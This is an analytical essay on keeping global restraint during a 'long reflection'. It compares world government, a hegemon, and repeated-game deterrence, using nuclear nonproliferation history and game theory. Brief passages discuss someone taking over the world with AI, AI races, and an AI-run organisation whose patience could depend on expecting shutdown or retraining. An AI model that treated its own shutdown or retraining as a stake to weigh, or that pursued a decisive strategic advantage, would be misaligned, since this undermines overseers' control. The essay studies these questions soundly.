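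### Wars to create or prevent it

Bostrom accepts that trying to create a singleton by force would be dangerous while its opponents still had significant power. Trying to prevent one could also be dangerous, because a government that expected a rival to gain control of the world next year might attack this year, even if the rival's intentions were good.

Consent is a safer route to world government. Caplan, who opposes world government, observes that the countries of Western and Central Europe moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest. That took half a century, and an intelligence explosion might allow only months. He also thought it highly implausible that anyone could keep a monopoly on a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology long enough to realign world politics, because modern communications would spread it. This is less reassuring than it was in 2008 if progress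 in AI can speed up further progress. Bostrom had suggested to him that a democratic world government, set up early, might protect the world against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. The faster a lead in AI could become decisive, the stronger the case for that suggestion.

### Mutual restraint without a ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes "negarchy", an order that rests mainly on mutual restraints, as an alternative to both anarchy among states and a hierarchy in which order comes from subordination. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), reviewing Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007), explains that Deudney thinks security depends on restraints on violence. Some restraints already exist because of circumstances, such as a mountain range or the absence of advanced weapons, and people have to build the rest. As technology removes the natural restraints over larger areas,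 people have to build political ones on the same scale. Deudney concludes in *Bounding Power* that security now requires a mutually restraining world government.

Deudney proposes a form of world government whose members would check one another instead of taking orders from the centre. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts this with the "Weberian" position that only an authoritative world state can solve the nuclear problem. Deudney's proposal relies on internal balances of power and strong arms control institutions, with members keeping enough strength to stop the enforcers from becoming rulers. This is the best reply to the objection that nothing outside a world authority could correct it, because its own members would do so.

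Members strong enough to check the centre of a union may also be strong enough to leave it. Deudney treats the founding of the United States as the high point of the republican tradition. That union was 72 years old when southern states began a civil war over their secession, and it survived because the federal government won. Inoguchi asks how the world could reach such an order without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy, and who would persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons.

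The voting rule in a union of this kind also matters, because a rule that makes it easier to end the reflection makes a premature launch more likely. Suppose five members vote independently, and all must approve any launch or any decision to end the reflection. If each has a 20% chance of supporting a premature launch, the chance that all five approve is about 0.03%. But if each has a 90% chance of agreeing to end the reflection once it is complete, the chance that all five agree is only 59%. Requiring four votes out of five raises that to 92%, and raises the chance of a premature launch to about 0.7%.

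### Where people would reflect better

Restraint is only useful if people reach better conclusions while it lasts, and it is unclear whether they would do so under one authority or under many. MacAskill favours many. He argues that the struggle for total power selects for manipulative and cruel people, that concentrated power removes the public argument through which societies make moral progress, and that a lone ruler would have nobody with different values to trade with. MacAskill and Hadshar add that moral diversity makes it more likely that at least some of those in charge are thoughtful. In their view, most of the gain comes from going from one person to a hundred million, an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and including the remaining billions adds far less. The number of people is a crude measure of diversity, however, since a hundred million people with the same media and the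 same AI advisers may hold few distinct views.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy, is less sure. Someone who took over the world with AI might need less political cunning than past dictators and more technical foresight, so he doubts that such a person would have worse values than the average human. He expects AI systems optimised for persuasion to replace human debate and break whatever has produced moral progress so far, even if power stays dispersed. He thinks a wise ruler could use AI to build new mechanisms for progress, while competing powers might derail philosophy before anyone gets it right. He grants that decentralisation seems to have worked better historically.

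Dai's argument is strongest where powers use persuasion as a weapon against one another. It is weaker as a case for a ruler, because it assumes that the ruler is wise and will stay wise, and it gives nobody else a way to intervene if the ruler is not. Having more powers also makes good reflection more likely but restraint by all of them less likely. If each of five powers has an independent 30% chance of being thoughtful, the chance that at least one is thoughtful is 83%, and the chance that all are is 0.24%. Only one power has to discover a good argument, provided that others can recognise it, but every power has to show restraint. This favours many centres of thought under one rule about irreversible actions.

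### Comparing the two kinds of failure

Unlike several powers, which fail when one of them defects, a single authority fails mainly when someone captures it permanently. Suppose there is a 5% chance over 1,000 years that somebody evades the authority and takes an irreversible action, and that the chance of permanent capture is 25%, a figure from Caplan that he did not intend for this purpose. The right-hand column below covers cases in which a defector takes half of the future's value and the rest stays open. In both columns, permanent capture loses everything.

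| Arrangement over 1,000 years | Chance of no permanent failure | Average share of the future left open, if a defector takes half |
|---|---|---|
| Five powers, each 0.01% likely to defect per year | 61% | 80% |
| Five powers, each 0.002% likely to defect per year | 90% | 95% |
| One authority, 25% chance of permanent capture | 71% | 73% |
| One authority, with half of those captures reversed | 82% | 84% |

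The authority does better than five powers with a 0.01% yearly rate of defection if its chance of permanent capture is below about 36%. This assumes that a single defection loses everything, as one with a doomsday weapon would. If a defector can take only half, as with some space launches, the threshold falls to about 18%. The second figure is biased toward the five powers, because it assumes that the others keep holding back after the first defection.

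The table also leaves out the risks of creating the authority. If doing so carried more than a 15% chance of a war that ended civilization, the authority would lose its advantage over the five powers in the first column (71% against 61%).

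## Restraint enforced by one dominant power without world government

A hegemon, a state strong enough to set and enforce rules for others without governing them, might be able to secure restraint without the dangers of founding a world government. Other countries would keep their own laws, armies and leaders, and the hegemon would intervene only when one of them prepared to take an irreversible action. Scholars have studied similar arrangements for half a century, mostly in trade and finance, under the name hegemonic stability theory. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes it as the view that concentrating power in one dominant state helps strong regimes develop, where a regime is a set of shared rules and expectations on some issue.

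### Why a dominant state would pay for order

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the theory its first form in *The World in Depression* (1973), where he asked why the slump of 1929 was so deep and long. Britain had earlier steadied the world economy by keeping its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, lending abroad when business slackened, and supplying cash in a panic. By 1929 Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States could but was unwilling. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs a single country to keep it stable.

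The argument for enforcement by one dominant power treats order as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose stability is worth 20 units a year to the world, split among states in proportion to the size of their economies, and costs 12 a year to supply. A state with 70% of the world economy receives 14, so it will pay the full cost even if nobody else contributes, and still gain 2. A state with 10% receives 2 and would never pay the full cost alone, but it benefits from the large state's spending without contributing.

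Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) gives a less generous account, in which the dominant state writes rules that suit its own interests and enforces them through military strength and prestige. Weaker states comply partly because they benefit from the order and partly because they fear the consequences of refusing. The order decays as the costs of dominance rise and the skills and technology behind the hegemon's lead spread to others. Eventually the rules no longer match the distribution of power, and in Gilpin's reading of history, a great war has usually decided who would write the next set. Both accounts predict that order will weaken as the hegemon declines.

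### What the trade record shows

In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, Krasner (1976) tested the prediction on a century and a half of trade. He argued that open trade raises a large, advanced state's income and growth, and gives it political leverage because it would lose less than its partners if trade stopped. Such a state can attract others with access to its market, or punish them by withholding grants and undercutting their exports. He thought force was an inefficient way to change economic policy and unlikely to be used against medium-sized states. He measured openness by tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and the concentration of trade within regional blocs.

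| Period | Trade | Leading state | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opening | Britain, rising | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Closing modestly | Britain, starting to decline | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Opening | Britain, declining further | No |
| 1919–1939 | Closing | United States, strongest but inactive | No |
| 1945–1960 | Opening | United States, dominant | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | No clear turn to closure | United States, declining | No |

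*Krasner's six periods*

The theory fits only three of the six periods, which is weak support given that several of the same cases inspired it. Krasner explained the misfits by domestic politics, since earlier policies had strengthened groups at home who then blocked a change of course. The years between the wars matter most for a long reflection, when America had the world's strongest economy but led the way to protectionism. Its share of world trade was only 26% larger than the next state's, compared with about 100% for Britain in the late nineteenth century, and Krasner leaves open whether America's lead was enough to build an open system. Either way, American leaders made little effort to build one.

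Britain's order also had a large gap. By 1860 the American economy was bigger than the British one, and Britain could neither induce nor force the United States to lower its tariffs. Trade among European countries flourished despite this gap, but a ban on interstellar launches with a gap that large would achieve very little.

Timothy McKeown (1983) found that Britain had done little to press other European governments to cut their tariffs, which casts doubt on the theory's claims about coercion even in its best case. Edward Mansfield (1992) found that world trade was highest when power was either very concentrated or widely spread, and lowest in between. If restraint followed the same pattern, the most dangerous time would come when a hegemon had declined but a few large, unequal powers still dominated. Trade is an imperfect guide to restraint, however, because most countries benefit from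 trading, while a power that launches first may gain far more than it loses.

### Whether order can outlast the hegemon

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) accepts that a dominant state makes it easier to found a regime but argues that the regime need not collapse when that state declines. Regimes make agreements easier to negotiate, show governments what others are doing, and link issues so that a state that cheats on one may lose on others. Because the work of building them is already done, governments may keep institutions that they could no longer create. Keohane pointed to rich countries' continued cooperation on trade, money and oil after the American lead had shrunk. On this view, a hegemon could use its strongest decades to set up inspections that would continue without it. But Keohane's regimes could survive some cheating because governments had time to respond, and a launch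 at a large fraction of the speed of light would leave them very little time.

Duncan Snidal raises a more basic objection in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985). He separates a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one and argues that both assume the issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively. The second assumption will probably fail, because a few large states may find it worthwhile to supply the good together.

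In the example above, suppose the hegemon's share of the world economy falls from 70% to 40%, and the other three states have 30%, 20% and 10%. Stability is now worth 8 to the hegemon and 6, 4 and 2 to the others. None of them would pay the full 12 alone, and the simple theory predicts that order will end once the largest share drops below 60%. But stability is worth 14 in total to the two largest states. If the hegemon pays 7 and the second state pays 5, each gains 1. The second state could try to free ride, but the hegemon would then need contributions from both smaller states, and either could block the deal by refusing.

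The number of states that must agree rises as power spreads. With ten equal powers, each would receive 2, and seven would have to contribute before any of them gained. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) judged Snidal's defence of his conclusion ill-founded but reached the same conclusion with a different model. The claim that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline therefore does not rest on one set of assumptions.

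Snidal's argument is about who will pay and does not show that everyone else will obey. Restraint is a weakest-link problem, so two powers could pay for the best inspectors in the world and still fail if a third launched. The group would have to be strong enough to stop every outsider, and its members would have to stop one another. Their ability to inspect one another is an advantage over a lone hegemon, which nobody is in a position to inspect. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a few great powers can jointly act as hegemon, but only if an institution shapes their conduct. Otherwise they face the usual distrust, poor information and temptation to break agreements.

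### Nuclear weapons as the closest case

The spread of nuclear weapons is the best historical test, because the strongest states used both favours and threats to stop others from acquiring them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, divides its members into states that may keep nuclear weapons and states that must never acquire them. In return, the second group gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the first group to negotiate towards disarmament.

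West Germany pursued the bomb from 1954 to 1969, which suggests that American protection, a common explanation for restraint among allies of the United States, may not be enough. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) argues that a patron may also have to threaten to abandon its client militarily. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The threat of abandonment was powerful because the Soviet army was across the border, and a country that did not depend on American troops could have ignored it.

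Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), describe the Nonproliferation Treaty as a bargain between the superpowers. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more nuclear states, but each would have been reluctant to hold back its own allies while the other armed its allies. The treaty let them cooperate, each pressuring the states it could influence. This is close to Snidal's small group, and it shows how rivals with tens of thousands of warheads pointed at each other could enforce a rule on everybody else.

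The rule did not stop every country. India and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Israel, which also stayed outside, is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the 1960s. The three newcomers since 1970 amount to about one every 19 years. If newcomers appear at random and at that rate, the chance of no more is about 59% over ten years and about 0.5% over a century.

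A nonproliferation regime can be valuable even if it doesn't stop every country. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine do. South Africa also dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Interstellar probes could not be recalled, so a regime that limited launches only this well would have failed.

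It is uncertain how much of the success is due to the dominant powers. American Affairs' *A New Nuclear Order*, an essay urging the United States to leave the treaty, argues that states decide according to their own security. Spain and Japan have relied on American protection, and Vietnam did not want to provoke China. Even in these examples, restraint depended largely on a strong state, either as protector or as threat. The essay's account of Libya does more damage to the case for enforcement by a dominant power. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, just after the invasion of Iraq, and eight years later the United States helped to overthrow its government. Other rulers could reasonably conclude that giving in to the dominant power would not save them.

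### Where the treaty stands in 2026

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) held a review conference in New York in April and May 2026 but could not agree on a final document. The two previous conferences had also failed, and the last agreed text dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping the line, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

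After those attacks began in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. It later readmitted inspectors to some undamaged sites but kept them out of the bombed ones. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). When the board did the same in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China, which both have vetoes on the Council, voted against the report, so the Council is unlikely to act.

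The contrast between 2006 and 2026 supports Coe and Vaynman's account, since formal enforcement works only when the great powers want the same thing. A hegemon can still use force without the Council, but the strikes that may have delayed Iran's programme also ended the inspections that would have shown how long the delay was.

Iran has not left the treaty, although leaving requires only three months' notice. By the end of October its parliament had registered ten proposals to withdraw (UA.News, *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*). In November the head of the parliament's security committee said that members would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to withdraw (Kommersant). The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, called withdrawal unwise and said his inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant (Haberler). Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 1 November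 that Iran remained a member and kept its commitments, while calls for withdrawal were growing (Khatiri, 2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*).

### Whether a unipolar world is peaceful

A unipolar system has one great power with no equal. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that such a system is peaceful and durable. He reasoned that America's lead in every kind of power was too large for any state to challenge, which ended the rivalry for leadership behind many great wars. Smaller powers also had less reason to compete with each other, because the leader could settle their disputes. He expected the system to last because any challenger in Europe or Asia would first alarm its own neighbours, who would turn to America for help.

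Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that unipolarity prevents war between great powers but encourages other kinds of war. Minor powers that reject the hegemon's terms have no great-power ally to protect them, so they have strong reasons to seek nuclear weapons, and the hegemon has strong reasons to stop them. Other minor powers may fight each other when the hegemon does not intervene. Monteiro counted the United States at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War.

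The two arguments are largely compatible. Wohlforth's matters more if only great powers can take irreversible actions, because the hegemon would have no equal willing to race it. Monteiro's matters more as launch technology or advanced AI becomes cheap enough for smaller states, since restraint would then be most likely to fail among the defiant ones. The conflict with Iran looks much like the kind Monteiro described. Wohlforth's claim about durability has held up less well, and American Affairs now describes the United States as the strongest of many poles.

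### The three tests

The first gap in enforcement by a hegemon is the hegemon itself. Every other power faces an enforcer, but nothing stops the hegemon from taking irreversible action. It need not fear that a rival will act first, but a large enough gain could still tempt it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar exemption for the five states it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. In January 2025, America and Russia held about 90% of the world's 12,241 warheads, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

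A hegemon's lead also erodes, sometimes quickly. In Krasner's data, Britain's share of world trade fell from 2.2 times the next largest in 1880 to 1.2 times in 1913, and America's fell from 2.15 to 1.18 times between 1958 and 1973. The five-power calculation assumes that each power has a 0.1% yearly chance of trying to defect, and that a hegemon stops 98% of attempts by the other four but none of its own. The hegemon then raises the chance of getting through a century from 61% to about 90%. If its power disappears after that century, the chance of getting through the full 1,000 years is only 1%, compared with 0.7% without a hegemon. A hegemon might therefore be quite useful for a reflection that AI had shortened to a few decades. It may be most dangerous near the end of its lead, when it has reason to launch, or to attack a rising rival, before it loses the ability.

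The hegemon could easily revise the ban, relaxing it when it judged the reflection complete or when that suited its own plans, and the other powers would have no vote. Powerful states also tend to write rules that preserve their position. For example, amending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the approval of all five nuclear states it recognises. Hardline politicians in Iran cite this division between haves and have-nots as a reason to leave the treaty, and they would probably also object to a ban on launches that exempted the country enforcing it.

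### When a hegemon becomes a singleton

A hegemon can lose control if its rivals grow, combine against it or act where it cannot reach. It becomes a singleton, in Bostrom's sense, when it can prevent all three and controls the major features of its domain. It need not annex other countries, which could keep their own parliaments while it decided whether they could ever build a rocket or train a powerful AI system.

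Growth rates largely determine whether a hegemon loses or extends its lead. A state three times as strong as its nearest rival would lose its lead in about 55 years if the rival gained 2% on it each year. If the state pulled away by 10% a year, it would be about 20 times as strong as the rival within two decades. An intelligence explosion could widen the lead this quickly, and control of scarce inputs such as advanced chips could keep it growing.

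If both sides had secure nuclear forces, a hegemon might be able to block launches into space but unable to dictate anything else to a nuclear-armed rival. Its position would then fall between that of a world authority and that of one power among several. It could still enforce a ban on launches as long as the rival would not risk nuclear war to break it. The arrangement would last only until one side found a reliable defence against the other's missiles.

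## Mutual restraint among patient powers that meet again and again

Powers of roughly equal strength can punish one another for defecting, even without a hegemon. Each might hold back because it expects to deal with the others for a long time and wants to keep their cooperation. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players face the same temptation to cheat round after round.

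In each round, both powers choose whether to hold back or defect. If both hold back, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, it receives T, the temptation, and the other receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Suppose T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A power then gains by defecting whatever its rival does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. If the two meet only once, both defect and receive 1 each, although both could have had 3.

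Repetition lets each power respond to what the other did before. How much this matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an actor values the next period relative to this one. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 90% of the same payoff today. δ also accounts for the chance that the actor will not survive to receive the payoff. A power with a 10% yearly chance of collapse has a δ of at most 0.9, however patient it is.

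### How patient the powers must be

Suppose that both powers hold back until one of them defects, after which both defect forever. A power that always holds back receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A power that defects receives T once and P in every later period, a total of T + δP/(1−δ). Holding back is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

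The top of the fraction is what a power gains in the period when it defects, and the bottom is how much its payoff falls once punishment starts. In the example, the fraction is 2/4, so δ must be at least 0.5.

A breach may go undetected for L periods, during which the defector receives T per period. Its payoff then falls to P. The defector's total discounted payoff is T(1−δ^L)/(1−δ) + δ^L·P/(1−δ), so a power does at least as well by showing restraint when δ^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). Fearon (1998) derives the same condition in continuous time in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*.

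| Periods before the breach is noticed | Lowest δ if T = 5 | Lowest δ if T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.9998 |

*Patience needed for restraint, with R = 3 and P = 1*

When T is 5, restraint holds only if each power values a payoff L periods away at least half as much as a payoff today. If each period is a year and a breach could stay hidden for a century, every power would have to discount the future by no more than about 0.7% a year. A bigger prize makes the standard much stricter. In Fearon's version, the discount rate and the detection lag matter only through their product, so inspections that cut the lag from ten years to one help as much as a tenfold cut in the discount rate.

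Many leaders would fail this standard. A leader with a 10% chance of losing office each year, who didn't care what happened afterwards, would hold back in the first example only if others would notice a breach within about six years. An institution with a 0.1% yearly chance of ending would hold back even if noticing took up to about 690 years. Fearon suspects that leaders' personal impatience explains little of the difference between states, and points instead to unstable governments, elections and domestic pressure to break agreements. An organisation run by AI systems could keep the same goals for centuries and might be the most patient of all, unless it expected to be shut down or retrained soon.

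Mutual restraint requires every power to be patient enough all the time. If leaders served ten years each, five powers would have 500 leaders in 1,000 years. If 1% of leaders were too impatient, the chance that none of the 500 would be is about 0.7%. A long-lived state is therefore an advantage only if its institutions can stop an impatient leader from acting.

The payoffs are not always those of a prisoner's dilemma, however. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. If a safe victory has a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of −C, a state sure of winning expects 0.85 − 0.15C from racing, which is negative once C passes about 5.7. When both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause.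 When they consider it somewhat less bad, each wants to pause if the other does, so the payoff for defecting alone (T) is below the payoff for mutual restraint (R), and the obstacle is mistrust. A state that is behind may still race while the leader pauses. Restraint could therefore be easier for technologies that endanger their owners, but an interstellar launch threatens the launcher much less, so T probably stays above R.

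### What the folk theorem adds

Permanent punishment is only one of many arrangements that patient players can sustain. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it informally before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. Each player's floor is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the example the floor is 1, because a power can always get at least that much by defecting. If both players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each more than its floor can arise in equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its own conduct alone.

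Fudenberg and Maskin also require threats to be credible, so that the punishers would want to carry them out when the time came. This is difficult when punishing hurts the punisher more than the target. In their solution for two players, each side responds to a breach by limiting the other's payoff as much as it can for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to cooperation. Any departure from the punishment restarts it. With three or more players, the others limit the defector's payoff in the same way for long enough to cancel its gain, then move to an arrangement that gives each punisher a small bonus.

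That bonus requires a way to reward the punishers without also rewarding the defector. Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate the problem with a game in which three players each pick one of two options, and each receives 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players could hold the third to 0, but only by accepting 0 themselves. However patient the players are, no credible equilibrium gives them an average payoff below 1/4, the same average they would get if each chose at random.

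The same difficulty could arise in a long reflection. If one power broke the restraint and the others abandoned it in response, they would punish the innocent along with the guilty and might end the reflection themselves. Sanctions aimed at one power, such as cutting off trade, would avoid this, but the other powers would have to share the cost.

A known final round also undermines restraint. If the powers agreed to end the reflection in exactly 1,000 years, nobody could punish a defection in the last year, so each would expect the others to defect then. Restraint in the year before could not prevent that, so they would expect defection in that year too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people often cooperate anyway in long games with a fixed end. One explanation is that each player suspects the other might punish a breach even against its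 own interest. Ending the reflection by a vote, at a date nobody could predict, would probably be safer than fixing the date in advance.

Laboratory experiments support the basic mechanism. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw decided whether each game continued, so the chance of another round served as δ. He used games of fixed length as controls. A longer expected future significantly reduced opportunism, and the effect closely followed the theory. Laboratory games have small stakes and last a few hours at most, so they are weak evidence about a breach that stays hidden for decades.

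The folk theorem also allows much worse outcomes than restraint. If each power expects the others to defect in every period, defecting is its best response, so permanent conflict is an equilibrium for patient and impatient powers alike. In Fudenberg and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma, permanent conflict is the only equilibrium when the discount factor δ is below 0.5, and many others become possible at 0.5. Patience therefore makes restraint possible but does not ensure that the powers will settle on it.

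### False alarms and forgiven breaches

Inspectors make mistakes. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) modelled a cartel whose members can see the market price but not how much their rivals sell. A low price might mean a member has cheated or that demand is weak. The members still have to start a price war when the price falls far enough, because otherwise everyone would cheat. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still happen when demand slumps.

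False alarms weaken the incentive to hold back in the same way impatience does. If ε is the chance of a false alarm in each period and the others always notice a real breach after one period, the condition under permanent punishment becomes δ(1−ε) ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). A 1% annual rate barely changes the incentives, raising the lowest δ that sustains restraint from 0.5 to about 0.505. But the chance of getting through a century without a false alarm is only 37%, and the first one would trigger permanent punishment. If punishments lasted ten years instead, the powers would spend about 9% of their time under punishment. That might be tolerable if the punishment were a trade embargo, but if it were a burst of launches, a single false alarm would end the restraint.

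Patient powers can deter breaches even when detection is poor. With the original payoffs, a δ of 0.99 and a 1% yearly rate of false alarms, the threat of permanent punishment deters a breach that has only about a 3% chance of raising the alarm each year. The evidence must also identify who committed the breach. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that the folk theorem can still hold when evidence is noisy if, roughly, a breach by one player never produces the same pattern of evidence as a breach by another. Satellites that detected a launch without showing which of two powers was responsible would not meet this condition.

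A power known to be guilty may still escape punishment, because punishing it can hurt the punisher too. After a breach in the example, punishment would give both powers 1 in every period, while agreeing to forget the breach would return them to 3. A power that expects to be forgiven has less reason to fear the threat. One remedy is for the defector to hold back for one period while the other power defects, after which both return to restraint. The injured power gets 5 in that period, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The defector gains 2 when it cheats and loses 3 in the next period, which is enough to deter it if δ is at least about 0.67. During a long reflection, though, the injured power could not take the forbidden action as compensation, so the defector would have to provide something else, such as money or technology.

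### How patience can hurt

Powers have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and Fearon argues that patience can make agreement harder. In his model, two states first bargain over two possible agreements, each of which favours one of them, and both lose out until one concedes. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms, where a breach takes time to detect and brings permanent punishment. Both states discount the future at the same constant rate. The more they care about the future, the more each gains from its preferred agreement and the less it loses by waiting another year, so they hold out for longer.

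In one of Fearon's examples, winning the better deal is worth 20% more than accepting the worse one. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the average delay before agreement in the least efficient equilibrium is one year. At 0.7%, the rate needed to deter a breach that stays hidden for a century, it is about 14 years. In another version, neither state knows how much the other loses from delay, and the stakes are larger relative to those losses. The average delay is then about 11 years at 10% and more than 150 years at 0.7%. The powers would have no agreed restraint during these delays.

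These figures depend on there being only two possible deals. Fearon acknowledges that states can often split the difference, and that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when they can. In talks among many states, the fear of exclusion can also push a stubborn state to settle. For example, France and Germany threatened to form a free trade area without Britain when talks on the Single European Act stalled. Such a threat would be weak in a long reflection, because a pact that left out a capable power would fail.

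Fearon supports the argument with cases rather than a systematic test. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to face each other for a long time, which should have favoured cooperation, yet they kept up a costly arms race. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it for little in return. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made the key concessions in May 1967, shortly before the American government's authority to negotiate expired.

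Fearon could not measure discount rates directly, and poor monitoring also held back arms control in the 1950s. He adds that governments bargain seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce the agreement. So good compliance with existing treaties is only weak evidence that cheating would be rare under a more demanding one.

*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996), however, models rivals who compete for resources over time and cannot settle peacefully. The more these rivals value the future, the more they waste on conflict. Waste also rises with their initial resources, how fast those resources could grow, and how effective conflict is. Advanced AI could raise the last two considerably.

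Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict*, allow a settlement and show that patient rivals may still choose to fight. In their model, two equally strong sides arm and then divide a resource, once today and once in the future. They can agree on today's division but cannot make a binding agreement about future arms. If they fight, the war destroys part of the resource in both periods. The winner takes the rest, and the loser is eliminated, so the winner no longer needs weapons. Let λ be the weight that each side puts on the future. When arms are as effective as the model allows, both sides prefer war if it destroys less than λ/(2+3λ) of the resource. That threshold is 4% when λ is 0.1 and 20% when λ is 1. (A power may also fight because it expects to become weaker, but these sides are equal.)

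McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a related theory in the laboratory and found that open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. This is compatible with Dal Bó's result because a player who cheated in his games faced the same choices in the next round, whereas in the theory McBride and Skaperdas tested, open conflict changes the two sides' future positions. Fearon similarly argues that a faction that gains power under a civil war settlement can eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents with a single defection, so the threat of retaliation may not hold it to the deal.

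A more patient power gives more weight to lasting consequences, whether punishments or advantages. Let W be what a defector receives in each period after the others find out. Restraint is then at least as good as defection when R ≥ (1−δ^L)T + δ^L·W. In the original example W is 1, and a sufficiently patient power holds back. If W were 4, no δ would be high enough, because both T and W would exceed R. Repetition can therefore sustain restraint only if the game continues after a breach and the other powers can still reach the defector to keep W below R.

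## Deterrence, and actions whose payoff retaliation cannot reach

A launch to another star could put a defector's gains beyond the other powers' reach. Deterrence might still prevent such a launch. It can work by punishment, which threatens retaliation after the act, or by denial, which discourages the act by making it unlikely to succeed.

Nuclear strategy has relied mostly on punishment, because denial is so difficult. Before 1945, fortifications and ordinary armies could hold off an invasion, and in the First World War defence was even stronger than attack. *colder war* observes that the only defence against nuclear bombs is to dig as deep as possible. If one side fires 1,000 warheads and the other shoots down 90% of them, the remaining 100 could still destroy most of the defender's large cities. Punishment requires much less. If the victim can keep 5% of its own 1,000 warheads safe, perhaps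 in submarines, it can destroy 50 cities in return, and an attacker who cares about those cities will not start the war.

The difference matters more when the prize is large. Let s be the chance that a forbidden act succeeds, G the value of the prize, p the chance that the other powers retaliate, and C the harm retaliation would do. A power that weighs only these has no reason to act when sG < pC. A nuclear attacker can gain only a limited prize and could lose nearly everything. A power launching probes at other stars might value the prize at 1,000 and everything it owns at home at 10. Even if retaliation were certain and total, that power would hold back only if its chance of success were below 1%. C can never exceed the value of what retaliation can reach, so for a big enough prize, restraint has to depend mostly on denial, which lowers s.

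### How quickly a launch could happen

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy still within reach. Each probe carries a self-copying machine, or "replicator", which the paper assumes weighs 30 grams, since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Fixed launchers such as magnetic coilguns accelerate the probes, so each carries only the fuel it needs to brake on arrival.

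The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun. Construction begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet's rock and metal, turn it into collectors and put them into orbit. The collectors then beam back energy for more mining. If each batch takes five years to process, the machines use up the planet in 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four.

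| Rocket for braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
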